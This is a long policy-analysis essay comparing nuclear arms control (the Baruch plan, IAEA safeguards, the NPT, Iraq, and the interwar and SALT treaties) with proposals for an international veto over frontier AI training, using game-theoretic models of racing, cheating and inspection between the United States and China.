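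Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the chances of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But he helped draft the statement with which the majority rejected the plan, by 9 votes to 2, in April 1948. The majority called the inspections too weak to catch secret work and said that no nation could realistically renounce the bomb without assurance that all others would be prevented from making it. Goldschmidt noted with some embarrassment that by February 1986, 127 states had renounced it without that assurance by joining the NPT. He came to think that the majority had been too attached to the idea of world government to see the merits of the lesser plan.

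Historians doubt that either the American or the Soviet government was ready to compromise. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, neither showed any inclination to change its position in the second half of 1946. Holloway pointed out that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from theirs, so a coherent counter-proposal was useful to him even if he expected nothing from it. The first Soviet reactor started less than a week before the vote. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

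The evidence about Soviet intentions is strong, although Gromyko was recalling events long afterward and Sobolev's remark comes from an American record. American intentions are less clear. The consultants seem to have meant what they wrote, but in the summer of 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off even British scientists from American work. Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Wu reports that the government's leading scientific advisers expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years, which proved correct, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought 20 years more likely. If the government believed Groves, it had little reason to hurry or to offer Moscow better terms.

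Goldschmidt did not think either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. But he thought the majority might have missed a smaller chance, an early treaty that would have left two nuclear powers with a limited number of weapons each and prevented the much larger arsenals that followed.

### What the IAEA may approve

When states returned to the subject in the mid-1950s, they set up an agency to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that the help did not go into weapons. The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, contains something close to a licence. Article XII lets the Agency examine and approve the design of nuclear equipment and facilities, including reactors. The Agency may consider only whether the design would further a military purpose, meet health and safety standards and allow effective safeguards. It may also approve how used reactor fuel is chemically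 processed, the step that separates plutonium, and may require a state to deposit with it any surplus fissile material from this work.

However, these powers apply only to an "Agency project", for which a state has requested the Agency's help, or to another arrangement whose parties have asked it to apply safeguards. Even then, only the powers relevant to the project or arrangement apply. A state that builds a reactor with its own uranium and asks the Agency for nothing needs no approval under Article XII. If a state that has received help breaks the rules, the Agency can suspend the help, ask for the materials back and report the state to the Security Council. Each of the five recognised weapon states can veto enforcement there, a protection that Baruch wanted to remove.

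In practice, the Agency has claimed less authority than the article allows. Its 1965 safeguards rules limited design review to whether a facility would permit effective safeguards. From 1978 to 1982, government experts tried to design a system for depositing surplus plutonium with the Agency but could not agree on one.

### What inspectors may do in each kind of state

Under the NPT, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III obliges only the states without weapons to accept safeguards, and these must cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. All members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspectors to check the weapon states' arsenals.

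In a state without nuclear weapons, inspectors receive the design of a new plant before nuclear material arrives. They check the plant's records and material, seal containers and install cameras to try to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The Agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Iraq hid a weapons programme from these routine inspections until 1991. Since 1997, many states have accepted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice.

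Even so, these states do not need a licence from the Agency to build nuclear facilities. Japan built a large plant to separate plutonium and Brazil built one to enrich uranium, and both admitted inspectors. A state may even take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, as long as it first makes arrangements with the Agency and does not use the material in explosives.

The weapon states admit inspectors to some civilian plants by choice. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that safeguards would burden their nuclear firms and expose their trade secrets while American and British competitors were exempt. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to open their facilities to inspection, except those with direct significance for national security. France, the Soviet Union and China later made narrower offers.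 The American and British offers covered about as many facilities as all the states without weapons had, and inspecting them all would have doubled the Agency's safeguards budget. A group of states led by Australia proposed full inspection only for plants that were advanced in design or commercially sensitive, which Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed.

Under its agreement, the United States lists the eligible facilities and may remove any of them, and the Agency chooses from that list. An inspector at an American power plant can confirm that the plant's nuclear material accounts are correct, but learns nothing about how much plutonium the weapons programme holds. The American Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, contains most of the duties that other states accept. However, it excludes access to activities with "direct national security significance", and to places and information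 associated with them, and the United States decides when this exclusion applies.

| | NPT member without nuclear weapons | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | State outside the NPT, such as India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors cover | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Civilian facilities that the state offers and the Agency selects | Facilities and material named in particular agreements |
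| Work on nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Outside inspection | Outside inspection |
| Undeclared places | The Agency can ask for a special inspection, and an Additional Protocol widens access | Only the access that the state's own protocol grants | Little or no access |
| Power to stop a new weapons plant | The Agency can report a violation, and the Security Council can act | None | None through safeguards |

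International bodies have come closer to licensing when they dealt with weaker states. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council forced it to accept a ban on developing nuclear weapons and had the IAEA remove or destroy the equipment for making them. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted that it would need the Council's approval for each import of many kinds of nuclear equipment, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council's five permanent members, which decided in both cases, have never placed their own programmes under such a rule.

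### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually refer to the powers that the Agency has over states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and they choose which of their facilities the Agency may visit. If they agreed to an AI agency on the same pattern, they could exempt any developer that had already trained a model above some threshold, or any project significant to national security, and require everyone else to accept inspections. Military interest in AI is broad enough for the second exemption to cover most frontier developers.

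Exempting the leading AI states would damage an AI agreement more than exempting the weapon states damaged the NPT. The NPT was meant mainly to stop the bomb from spreading, and it could do much of that without restricting the five existing arsenals. A veto over AI is aimed at the most capable systems, so an agency that inspected data centres in Brazil and Japan but not in the United States or China would miss most of the danger.

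Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the Agency's tools for possible uses in AI. One tool, the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit, could become a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips and other hardware. She found the idea sound but rated its feasibility low, because it needs a central body with power to compel developers to report. Her most feasible suggestion was a public database of news, corporate announcements and research papers, partly because nobody needs a state's consent to build one. The tools that could support a veto therefore depend most on the leading states' agreement.

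The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks that those states will always refuse. It contains one failed negotiation with several possible causes: the start of the Cold War, Stalin's determination to have a bomb, Baruch's attack on the Security Council veto, and the quarrel over whether disarmament or control should come first. We can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The negotiators also didn't test prior approval in the form that Belfield and others propose for AI. The American plan would have taken dangerous plants away from nations, and the Soviet plan would have left them in national hands under inspectors who could only make recommendations. Neither would have let a government run such a plant under an international licence.

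The dispute over who acts first might also be easier to settle for AI. In 1946 the United States would have had to give up weapons it already had, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon a programme it had barely begun. A veto over future training runs would not require anyone to destroy an existing model, and both leading countries already have frontier developers. Finke estimates the American lead at seven months, far less than the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests. But American officials who expect their lead to grow may reason as Groves did, and a country seven months behind may suspect that a halt is meant to keep it there.

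The planners of 1946 could rely on the scarcity of uranium, an advantage that regulators of AI only partly share. Advanced chips are also scarce, but better algorithms can make up for a lack of them, whereas no discovery was going to let a country build a bomb from common materials. On the other hand, the consultants thought inspection hopeless when they expected a single plant to need hundreds of inspectors. Governments have since accepted far more inspection than the consultants foresaw, as under the INF Treaty, though without giving inspectors a say over what a state may build.

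South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then accepted full safeguards. It made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors later examined its records and facilities to confirm that nothing remained. The government had chosen to disarm and had done so in secret before inspectors arrived, and it faced no rival that was racing to build more.

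## Fear of falling behind a rival that cheats

The United States and China might each think a pause in AI development wise if both kept it and disastrous if only one did, and neither can assume the other would keep it. South Africa didn't have this problem when it dismantled its nuclear bombs, because it didn't have to worry that a competitor was about to build more. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when this fear would make a government refuse any limit and when better information about its rival could change its mind.

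### Racing and restraint

Suppose two states with equally good developers must each choose between restraint and racing. If both restrain, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and the state that falls behind loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. If one or both race, there is also a 10 per cent chance that developers lose control of an AI system, which harms both states equally. The table gives the average scores for two estimates of that harm.

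| Choices | Scores if losing control costs 50 | Scores if losing control costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A races, B restrains | A 5, B −15 | A −10, B −30 |
| A restrains, B races | A −15, B 5 | A −30, B −10 |
| Both race | A −5, B −5 | A −20, B −20 |

If losing control is valued at −50, A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −5 instead of −15 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get −5, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

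If the harm from losing control is 200, A still races if it expects B to race, but prefers to hold back if B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but mutual racing is also stable. A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the harm were 1,000, A should hold back even if it thought the chance of B doing so was only slightly over 10 per cent.

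The game changes when the harm from losing control reaches 100, the point at which the average harm from racing alone equals the value of the lead. A government that feared losing control enough might even stop while its rival kept racing. If two racing states ran a 20 per cent risk instead of 10, and the harm from losing control were 200, A would get −40 by joining B's race and −30 by staying out.

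Opponents of a pause often point out that a state that stops alone falls behind. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). This objection does not show which game the two countries are in, because stopping alone is the worst result in both columns of the table.

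*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. In its example, the United States gives itself a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent risk, so the United States would build. Evidence that lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice, at least for a government that cared only about avoiding disaster.

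The American and Chinese governments have so far acted as if falling behind were the greater danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes lawmakers in both countries retreating from stricter proposals as each country tried to keep up with the other. Lobbyists told Congress that safety rules would give away the American lead, and one warning in the Chinese debate was that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

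Racing fits a prisoner's dilemma, but a government in an assurance game would also race if it distrusted its rival. Some influential people now put more weight on the risk of losing control of AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter in 2026 urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. But neither Xi nor Trump has said how much of a lead he would give up to keep AI under human control.

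### Relative gains

So far the states have cared only about their own scores. The political scientist Joseph Grieco disputed this assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No authority stands above states to protect them, so he expected them to watch the gap between their gains and their partners' gains. He expressed a state's satisfaction with an agreement, U, as

U = V − k(W − V)

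where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Suppose an agreement gives the state 4 and its rival 6. At k = 1, U is 2 and the state accepts. At k = 2, U is 0 and the state is indifferent. At k = 3, U is −2, and the state refuses an agreement that would have made it better off.

A cap on training runs set somewhat above today's frontier might make both countries safer, but Chinese developers could catch up while American developers waited at the cap. A freeze at present capabilities would instead keep China behind. Each government could therefore object to an agreement even if it expected the other to comply.

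Sensitivity to gaps can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the right-hand column of the table, racing alone gives A −10 and B −30. Under Grieco's formula, A values racing alone at −10 + 20k, so it prefers this to mutual restraint whenever k exceeds one-half. If losing control meant a loss of 1,000, k would have to exceed 4.5 for A to prefer racing alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its opponent's capability. Grieco's formula has the same form, with a coefficient of k/(1 + k). The paper concludes that competition pushes states towards the minimum viable level of safety. It justifies valuing relative capability over safety by arguing that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk, whereas the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. But its measure of security subtracts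 nothing for losing control of AI. In the model, a state that pauses while its rival races can therefore only lose, so the prisoner's dilemma follows largely from how the model measures security.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) objected that Grieco had neglected what happens without an agreement. A state may dislike that an ally would gain more, but still join the alliance to avoid being destroyed by a common enemy. A government that saw uncontrolled AI as such an enemy could accept a smaller share of the benefits for the same reason.

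Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with gaps to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that builds on his work, describes the strength of this concern, k, as something to explain, because it varies with the security environment. On this view, k should be high for the American or Chinese government if its officials expect an AI lead to become a military advantage soon, and lower if they expect AI mainly to produce medicines and cheaper software.

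Duncan Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. He also found it much less important when the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma. A state with one competitor can deny it an advantage by refusing a deal, but in a group of twenty, the state that refuses also gives up gains that would have helped it against the other eighteen.

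Frontier AI has two leading powers, so it is close to Snidal's two-state case. This helps explain why Singapore can propose a framework convention with little apparent worry about who gains most. Grieco did not accept Snidal's and Powell's criticism. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange among the three, he argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell's model, though constructive, omitted other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps in gains.

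### The security dilemma

Two states may race even if neither wants an advantage. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they take similar steps. He considered it most severe when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

States often can't tell whether a rival's AI is meant for peaceful or hostile use. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers. A new data centre may train a commercial assistant or a military system, and the two look the same from outside. If a state built such a centre for work permitted under an agreement to slow down, its rival might reasonably think it was preparing to break out of the agreement. The rival would then expand its own capacity, which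 would seem to confirm the first state's fears.

American chip controls may have set off a similar exchange by encouraging China to develop a chip supply that Washington cannot restrict. This can happen without either government breaking a promise.

### When secret training would pay

Secretly breaking an agreement is worthwhile for a state only if it gains a lasting lead before others notice and respond. Otherwise, the state provokes a race in which it has little advantage.

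*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can advance at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, a race. Suppose two states with the same options agree to develop at half speed. If one secretly returns to full speed for eight months, it does eight months' work while its rival does four, and gains a four-month lead. If the rival then needs another four months to respond, which Finke gives as roughly the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, the lead grows to six months. If the rival instead detected the cheating after two months and responded immediately, the lead would be one month.

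Stricter limits increase the advantage a state can gain by cheating in secret. If two states agreed to stop development entirely, one that secretly continued for twelve months would gain a twelve-month lead. A stricter agreement, though safer if everyone complies, therefore needs to detect cheating sooner.

The current gap between the United States and China affects which would gain more from cheating. Finke estimated the gap at seven months. If Chinese developers could work as fast as American ones, they would need fourteen months of secret full-speed work to catch up under an agreement that halved the pace of development, and seven months under one that halted it. If the United States cheated, it could extend its lead from the first day. China might therefore have more to fear from a short violation, and the United States from a long one. The true gap is uncertain, however, because developers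 may keep their best models private. A secret run lasting months might also finish before an annual inspection took place.

It is much harder to estimate how long the lead would last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower racing at full speed never catches a leader that also races at full speed. In practice, the follower might catch up by stealing the leader's model weights or copying published methods. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals to deter cheating by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Carrying out the threat could end the lead, but at the risk of war.

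States that expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, so over three rounds each loses 3 or 15. A player that cheats once can expect its partner to retaliate in the next round. But according to the essay, the game changes if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no next round.

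Fear of a secret breakout is strongest among people who believe that one AI system could give its owner a decisive and permanent advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the risks of war and loss of control would also be greatest if they are right. A government that trained such a system in secret would run the same risk of losing control of it, perhaps with less outside scrutiny of its safety work. This should make cheating less attractive, but only to leaders who take the danger seriously.

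### What formal models of AI races find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in a 2016 model, in which each team chooses its level of precaution once, how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model also shows that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because teams in a close race cut safety further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that dividing the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

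Who bears the risk matters as much as the number of competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race between two companies. In each round, an unsafe company scores 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company scores 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, so two unsafe companies outscore two safe ones. The company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100, but each unsafe choice raises the risk that the company making it will fail. The game therefore fits a race in which a developer might ruin only itself better than one in which a disaster would strike both sides.

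In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster would harm both firms. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, a pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. At high levels, only pacing is. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing.

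Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and that safety advances at half their top speed. If the firms keep pace with safety, profits grow by only 10 per cent a year. Both firms would still do better by pacing together if racing carried an effective disaster risk above about 10 per cent a year. In the model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

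Pacing works in this model without a regulator because each firm sees when the other speeds up and can respond. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, longer delays made breaking away more attractive. The 2016 model, which found that information about rivals is dangerous, differs in that teams choose only once and cannot promise to slow down if others do. For governments, this suggests that information about a rival is more useful alongside an agreement that sets out how each side will respond.

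Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they modelled profit-seeking firms. Roussel and colleagues modelled states directly. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two states are nearly equal and value a lead more than they fear losing control, both race. If they fear losing control more, a mutual pause can become stable, though it may depend on trust. If that fear is stronger still, both pause without needing reassurance.

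In the model, the leading state can also pause because it fears catastrophe while the weaker one races in the hope of overtaking it. This outcome is closest to what worries American officials, who would want proof that China had stopped too. Roussel and colleagues found that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium they analyse. Like the other models, theirs can show which beliefs would support a pause, but it can't establish whether Xi or Trump holds them.

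### Whether monitoring would remove the fear

If fear of cheating were the only obstacle, a government that could reliably monitor its rival should be willing to make a deal. If each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back (an assurance game), evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough. If each side would gain by cheating whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma), monitoring would have to detect cheating early enough for retaliation to remove that gain.

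Such monitoring does not yet exist for AI. Baker and colleagues identified six possible layers of monitoring, including security features on chips, devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes, but warned that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A government may therefore have good reason to distrust a limit today. Monitoring might also create a security risk, since in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of arms control, inspection that would reassure one side can expose the other to attack.

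Still, a government worried mainly about cheating would have reason to offer to accept limits if others could prove compliance, and to fund better verification. The United States has instead rejected an international regulator on principle, without saying that verification would change its position. Trump's explanation that a leading country does not "open it up" would apply even to a rival that never cheated. China complains that American chip controls impose unequal terms, which better detection would not correct.

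Research on arms control gives similar reasons to doubt that monitoring would be enough. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problems of enforcement matter. Leaders may not see the consequences of failure as serious enough, or may fear that eagerness will invite demands for concessions elsewhere. The Cuban Missile Crisis made the danger of nuclear war vivid, but Weisiger doubted that later false alarms had much effect on governments' openness to arms control. AI incidents might therefore have to be much worse than this year's to change either country's position.

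Easier enforcement can even delay agreement. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states bargain harder when they expect the terms to last. If China and the United States could enforce a cap on AI development for decades, its level would matter more to both, and each might hold out for a better one.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Fear of cheating could be one reason, but these powers could also have wanted the technology whatever their rivals did.

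Fear of a cheating rival also does not explain why a state would object to a veto in particular. A government that trains a model in secret does not apply for a licence, so a licensing body's power to refuse one would not catch it. Inspectors might catch it, but they could just as well enforce a fixed cap instead of a veto.

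## Why inspection that proves compliance can also expose secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that most attempts at arms control fail because inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may also learn how to defeat that country. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It gives a state a reason to refuse inspection even if it means to keep its promises. Fear of cheating cannot explain the failures, they argue, because a government that wants to prove its compliance can always allow more inspection.

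### The players and the order of moves

The model has two states, A and B. B may build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent this. They also disagree over something they could divide, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period of the game.

In each period, A first chooses whether to make B an offer or take a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring, and then whether to accept the offer. If B rejects it, conflict follows. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in arming, which costs money and may fail. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns at once that B is stronger, and A has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt at the start of the next period. Monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a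 false alarm.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A rewards it with better offers, which stop if A catches B cheating. For the deal to hold, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter B (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that A would rather attack than keep the bargain (the security requirement).

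### How likely detection must be

B has no reason to cheat if A can offer a reward large enough to satisfy

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

Coe and Vaynman prove general results without using numbers, so the values below are invented. The letters k, V and W have different meanings here than in Grieco's formula, and k is now the cost of arming.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
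| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has failed so far | To be found |
| S | Surplus from the deal, beyond what both states would get without it | 2 |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment in arming | 0.1 |
| W | What B can expect once it has the weapon | 14 |
| V | What B can expect if A catches and punishes it | 8 |

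At a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 20 today. If conflict would leave A with 10 and B with 8, it would destroy the remaining 2, which is the surplus S that a deal can save.

The right-hand side of the condition is B's expected gain from cheating. B multiplies the prize for getting the weapon, W − V = 6, by its chance of success, discounts it for the delay, and subtracts the cost of arming, which leaves 1.04. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward, and B loses it if the investment succeeds, since everyone can see the result, or if it fails and A detects it. With these numbers the expected loss is 0.38 + 1.52τ, so τ must be at least about 0.43. If the prize were 8, τ would have to be at least about 0.68.

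A more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating would shift the balance of power more under a ban.

If the prize is 6 again but λ rises to 0.4, the temptation grows to 2.18, while B's expected loss is at most 1.9, even when detection is certain (τ = 1). Detection fails to deter B because A can respond only in the next period, and by then B has had a 40 per cent chance of getting the weapon.

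This seems to contradict one of the model's main results, that enough monitoring always permits a deal, however great the temptation, if the monitoring reveals nothing else of military use. But the proof in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* assumes periods so short that λ and k are very small. If a period in the last example were a year, and A could instead check and respond every quarter, B's chance of success before each response would fall from 40 per cent to about 12 per cent. With the same surplus and prize, a detection probability of about 0.26 per quarter would then be enough for a deal. The result therefore applies to rivals who can react before much arming has taken place. It is less reassuring if one undetected step could produce the whole advantage, as some people expect of a secret frontier training run.

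### How openness can become dangerous

Sometimes state A can check that state B is complying by using its own spies and satellites. A deal verified this way adds no new danger for B, because A would be watching anyway. Otherwise B must admit inspectors or hand over information, which may help A in a war or an arms race. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn its layout.

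A will keep the deal only if it gets at least what it could win by exploiting what it has learned. B must get at least what it could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. The disputed stream has to be large enough to satisfy both:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is A's value from conflict after monitoring has exposed B, and the 1 is the value of the current period. In the example with a prize of 6 and λ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 20 and X can be at most about 10.9. X was 10 without inspections, so B can safely reveal only a little.

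Suppose A can see nothing without B's help, and greater openness raises the chance of detection but also shifts some of the value of conflict from B to A. The table shows how the range of workable deals shrinks as the exposed information becomes more useful.

| Value that complete openness would shift to A | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe for B | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
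| 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | Wide |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | Narrower |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Very narrow |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | None |

The lowest workable τ rises because A has better prospects in a conflict and so would concede less to B in a deal. In the last row, any inspections thorough enough to deter B from cheating would tempt A to attack, so no deal is possible, although both states would prefer a deal to conflict.

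The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at. They can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The trade-off also depends on how secretive the rest of society is. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less left to reveal than one whose army runs the factories and also protects the government. Coe and Vaynman got similar results when they modelled two states that could both arm and inspect each other, where a trade-off too severe for either state rules out a mutual deal.

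### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to its disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The association's *Disarming Iraq* reports that the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), rid Iraq of most of its forbidden weapons capabilities. The inspectors left in 1998. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to stop these programmes, which were no longer running.

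Coe and Vaynman argue that American intelligence alone could not have supported a deal. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Inspectors would have needed to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

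In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The recordings are strong evidence for the trade-off, since officials talking in private had no reason to invent this fear.

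But Iraqi leaders also came to believe that the United States would keep the sanctions in place whatever Iraq did. In the model's terms, they did not expect the reward for complying, and safer inspections would not have changed that. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion, and they entered a presidential palace within weeks, but the invasion still came the following March. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is therefore too strong.

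### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. It admitted that small violations of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but expected to detect large ones.

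Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor. Factories that made civilian aeroplanes could switch to bombers, and conscription produced trained soldiers who returned to civilian jobs. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might find that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The conferences produced no limits on air or land forces.

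Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to explain why the same governments limited one kind of weapon and not the others. Negotiators could not agree on which weapons were offensive, so Coe and Vaynman doubt that governments had singled those out. The American worry about the Philippines fits their model well. Britain's worry fits less neatly, because Britain feared losing France's confidence more than giving an enemy useful information. It had promised in the Locarno treaty to help France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown that it might be unable to.

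It is also unclear whether inspection could have worked at all. Coe and Vaynman point out that Allied officials supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 and that both Britain and France thought the system effective. The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of technology and arms control, is less encouraging. Inspectors were supposed to separate ordinary machinery from machinery for making weapons, but many of Germany's 7,000 factories could produce both civilian goods and arms. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. If inspectors with a victor's powers could miss this, limits on aircraft and armies might have failed even if no government had had secrets to protect.

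### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early. The CIA estimated in 1951 that unrestricted inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to learn more about general conditions in the closed Soviet society.

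In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels and allow extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Privately, American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their missile plants either, because the inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that help warheads get through defences. But the officials could not see how to check Soviet compliance without similar visits to Soviet plants.

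The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 (Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). The United States had dropped its demand for inspections because it now thought satellites were good enough to detect cheating. Satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better unilateral monitoring had made a deal possible without inspections.

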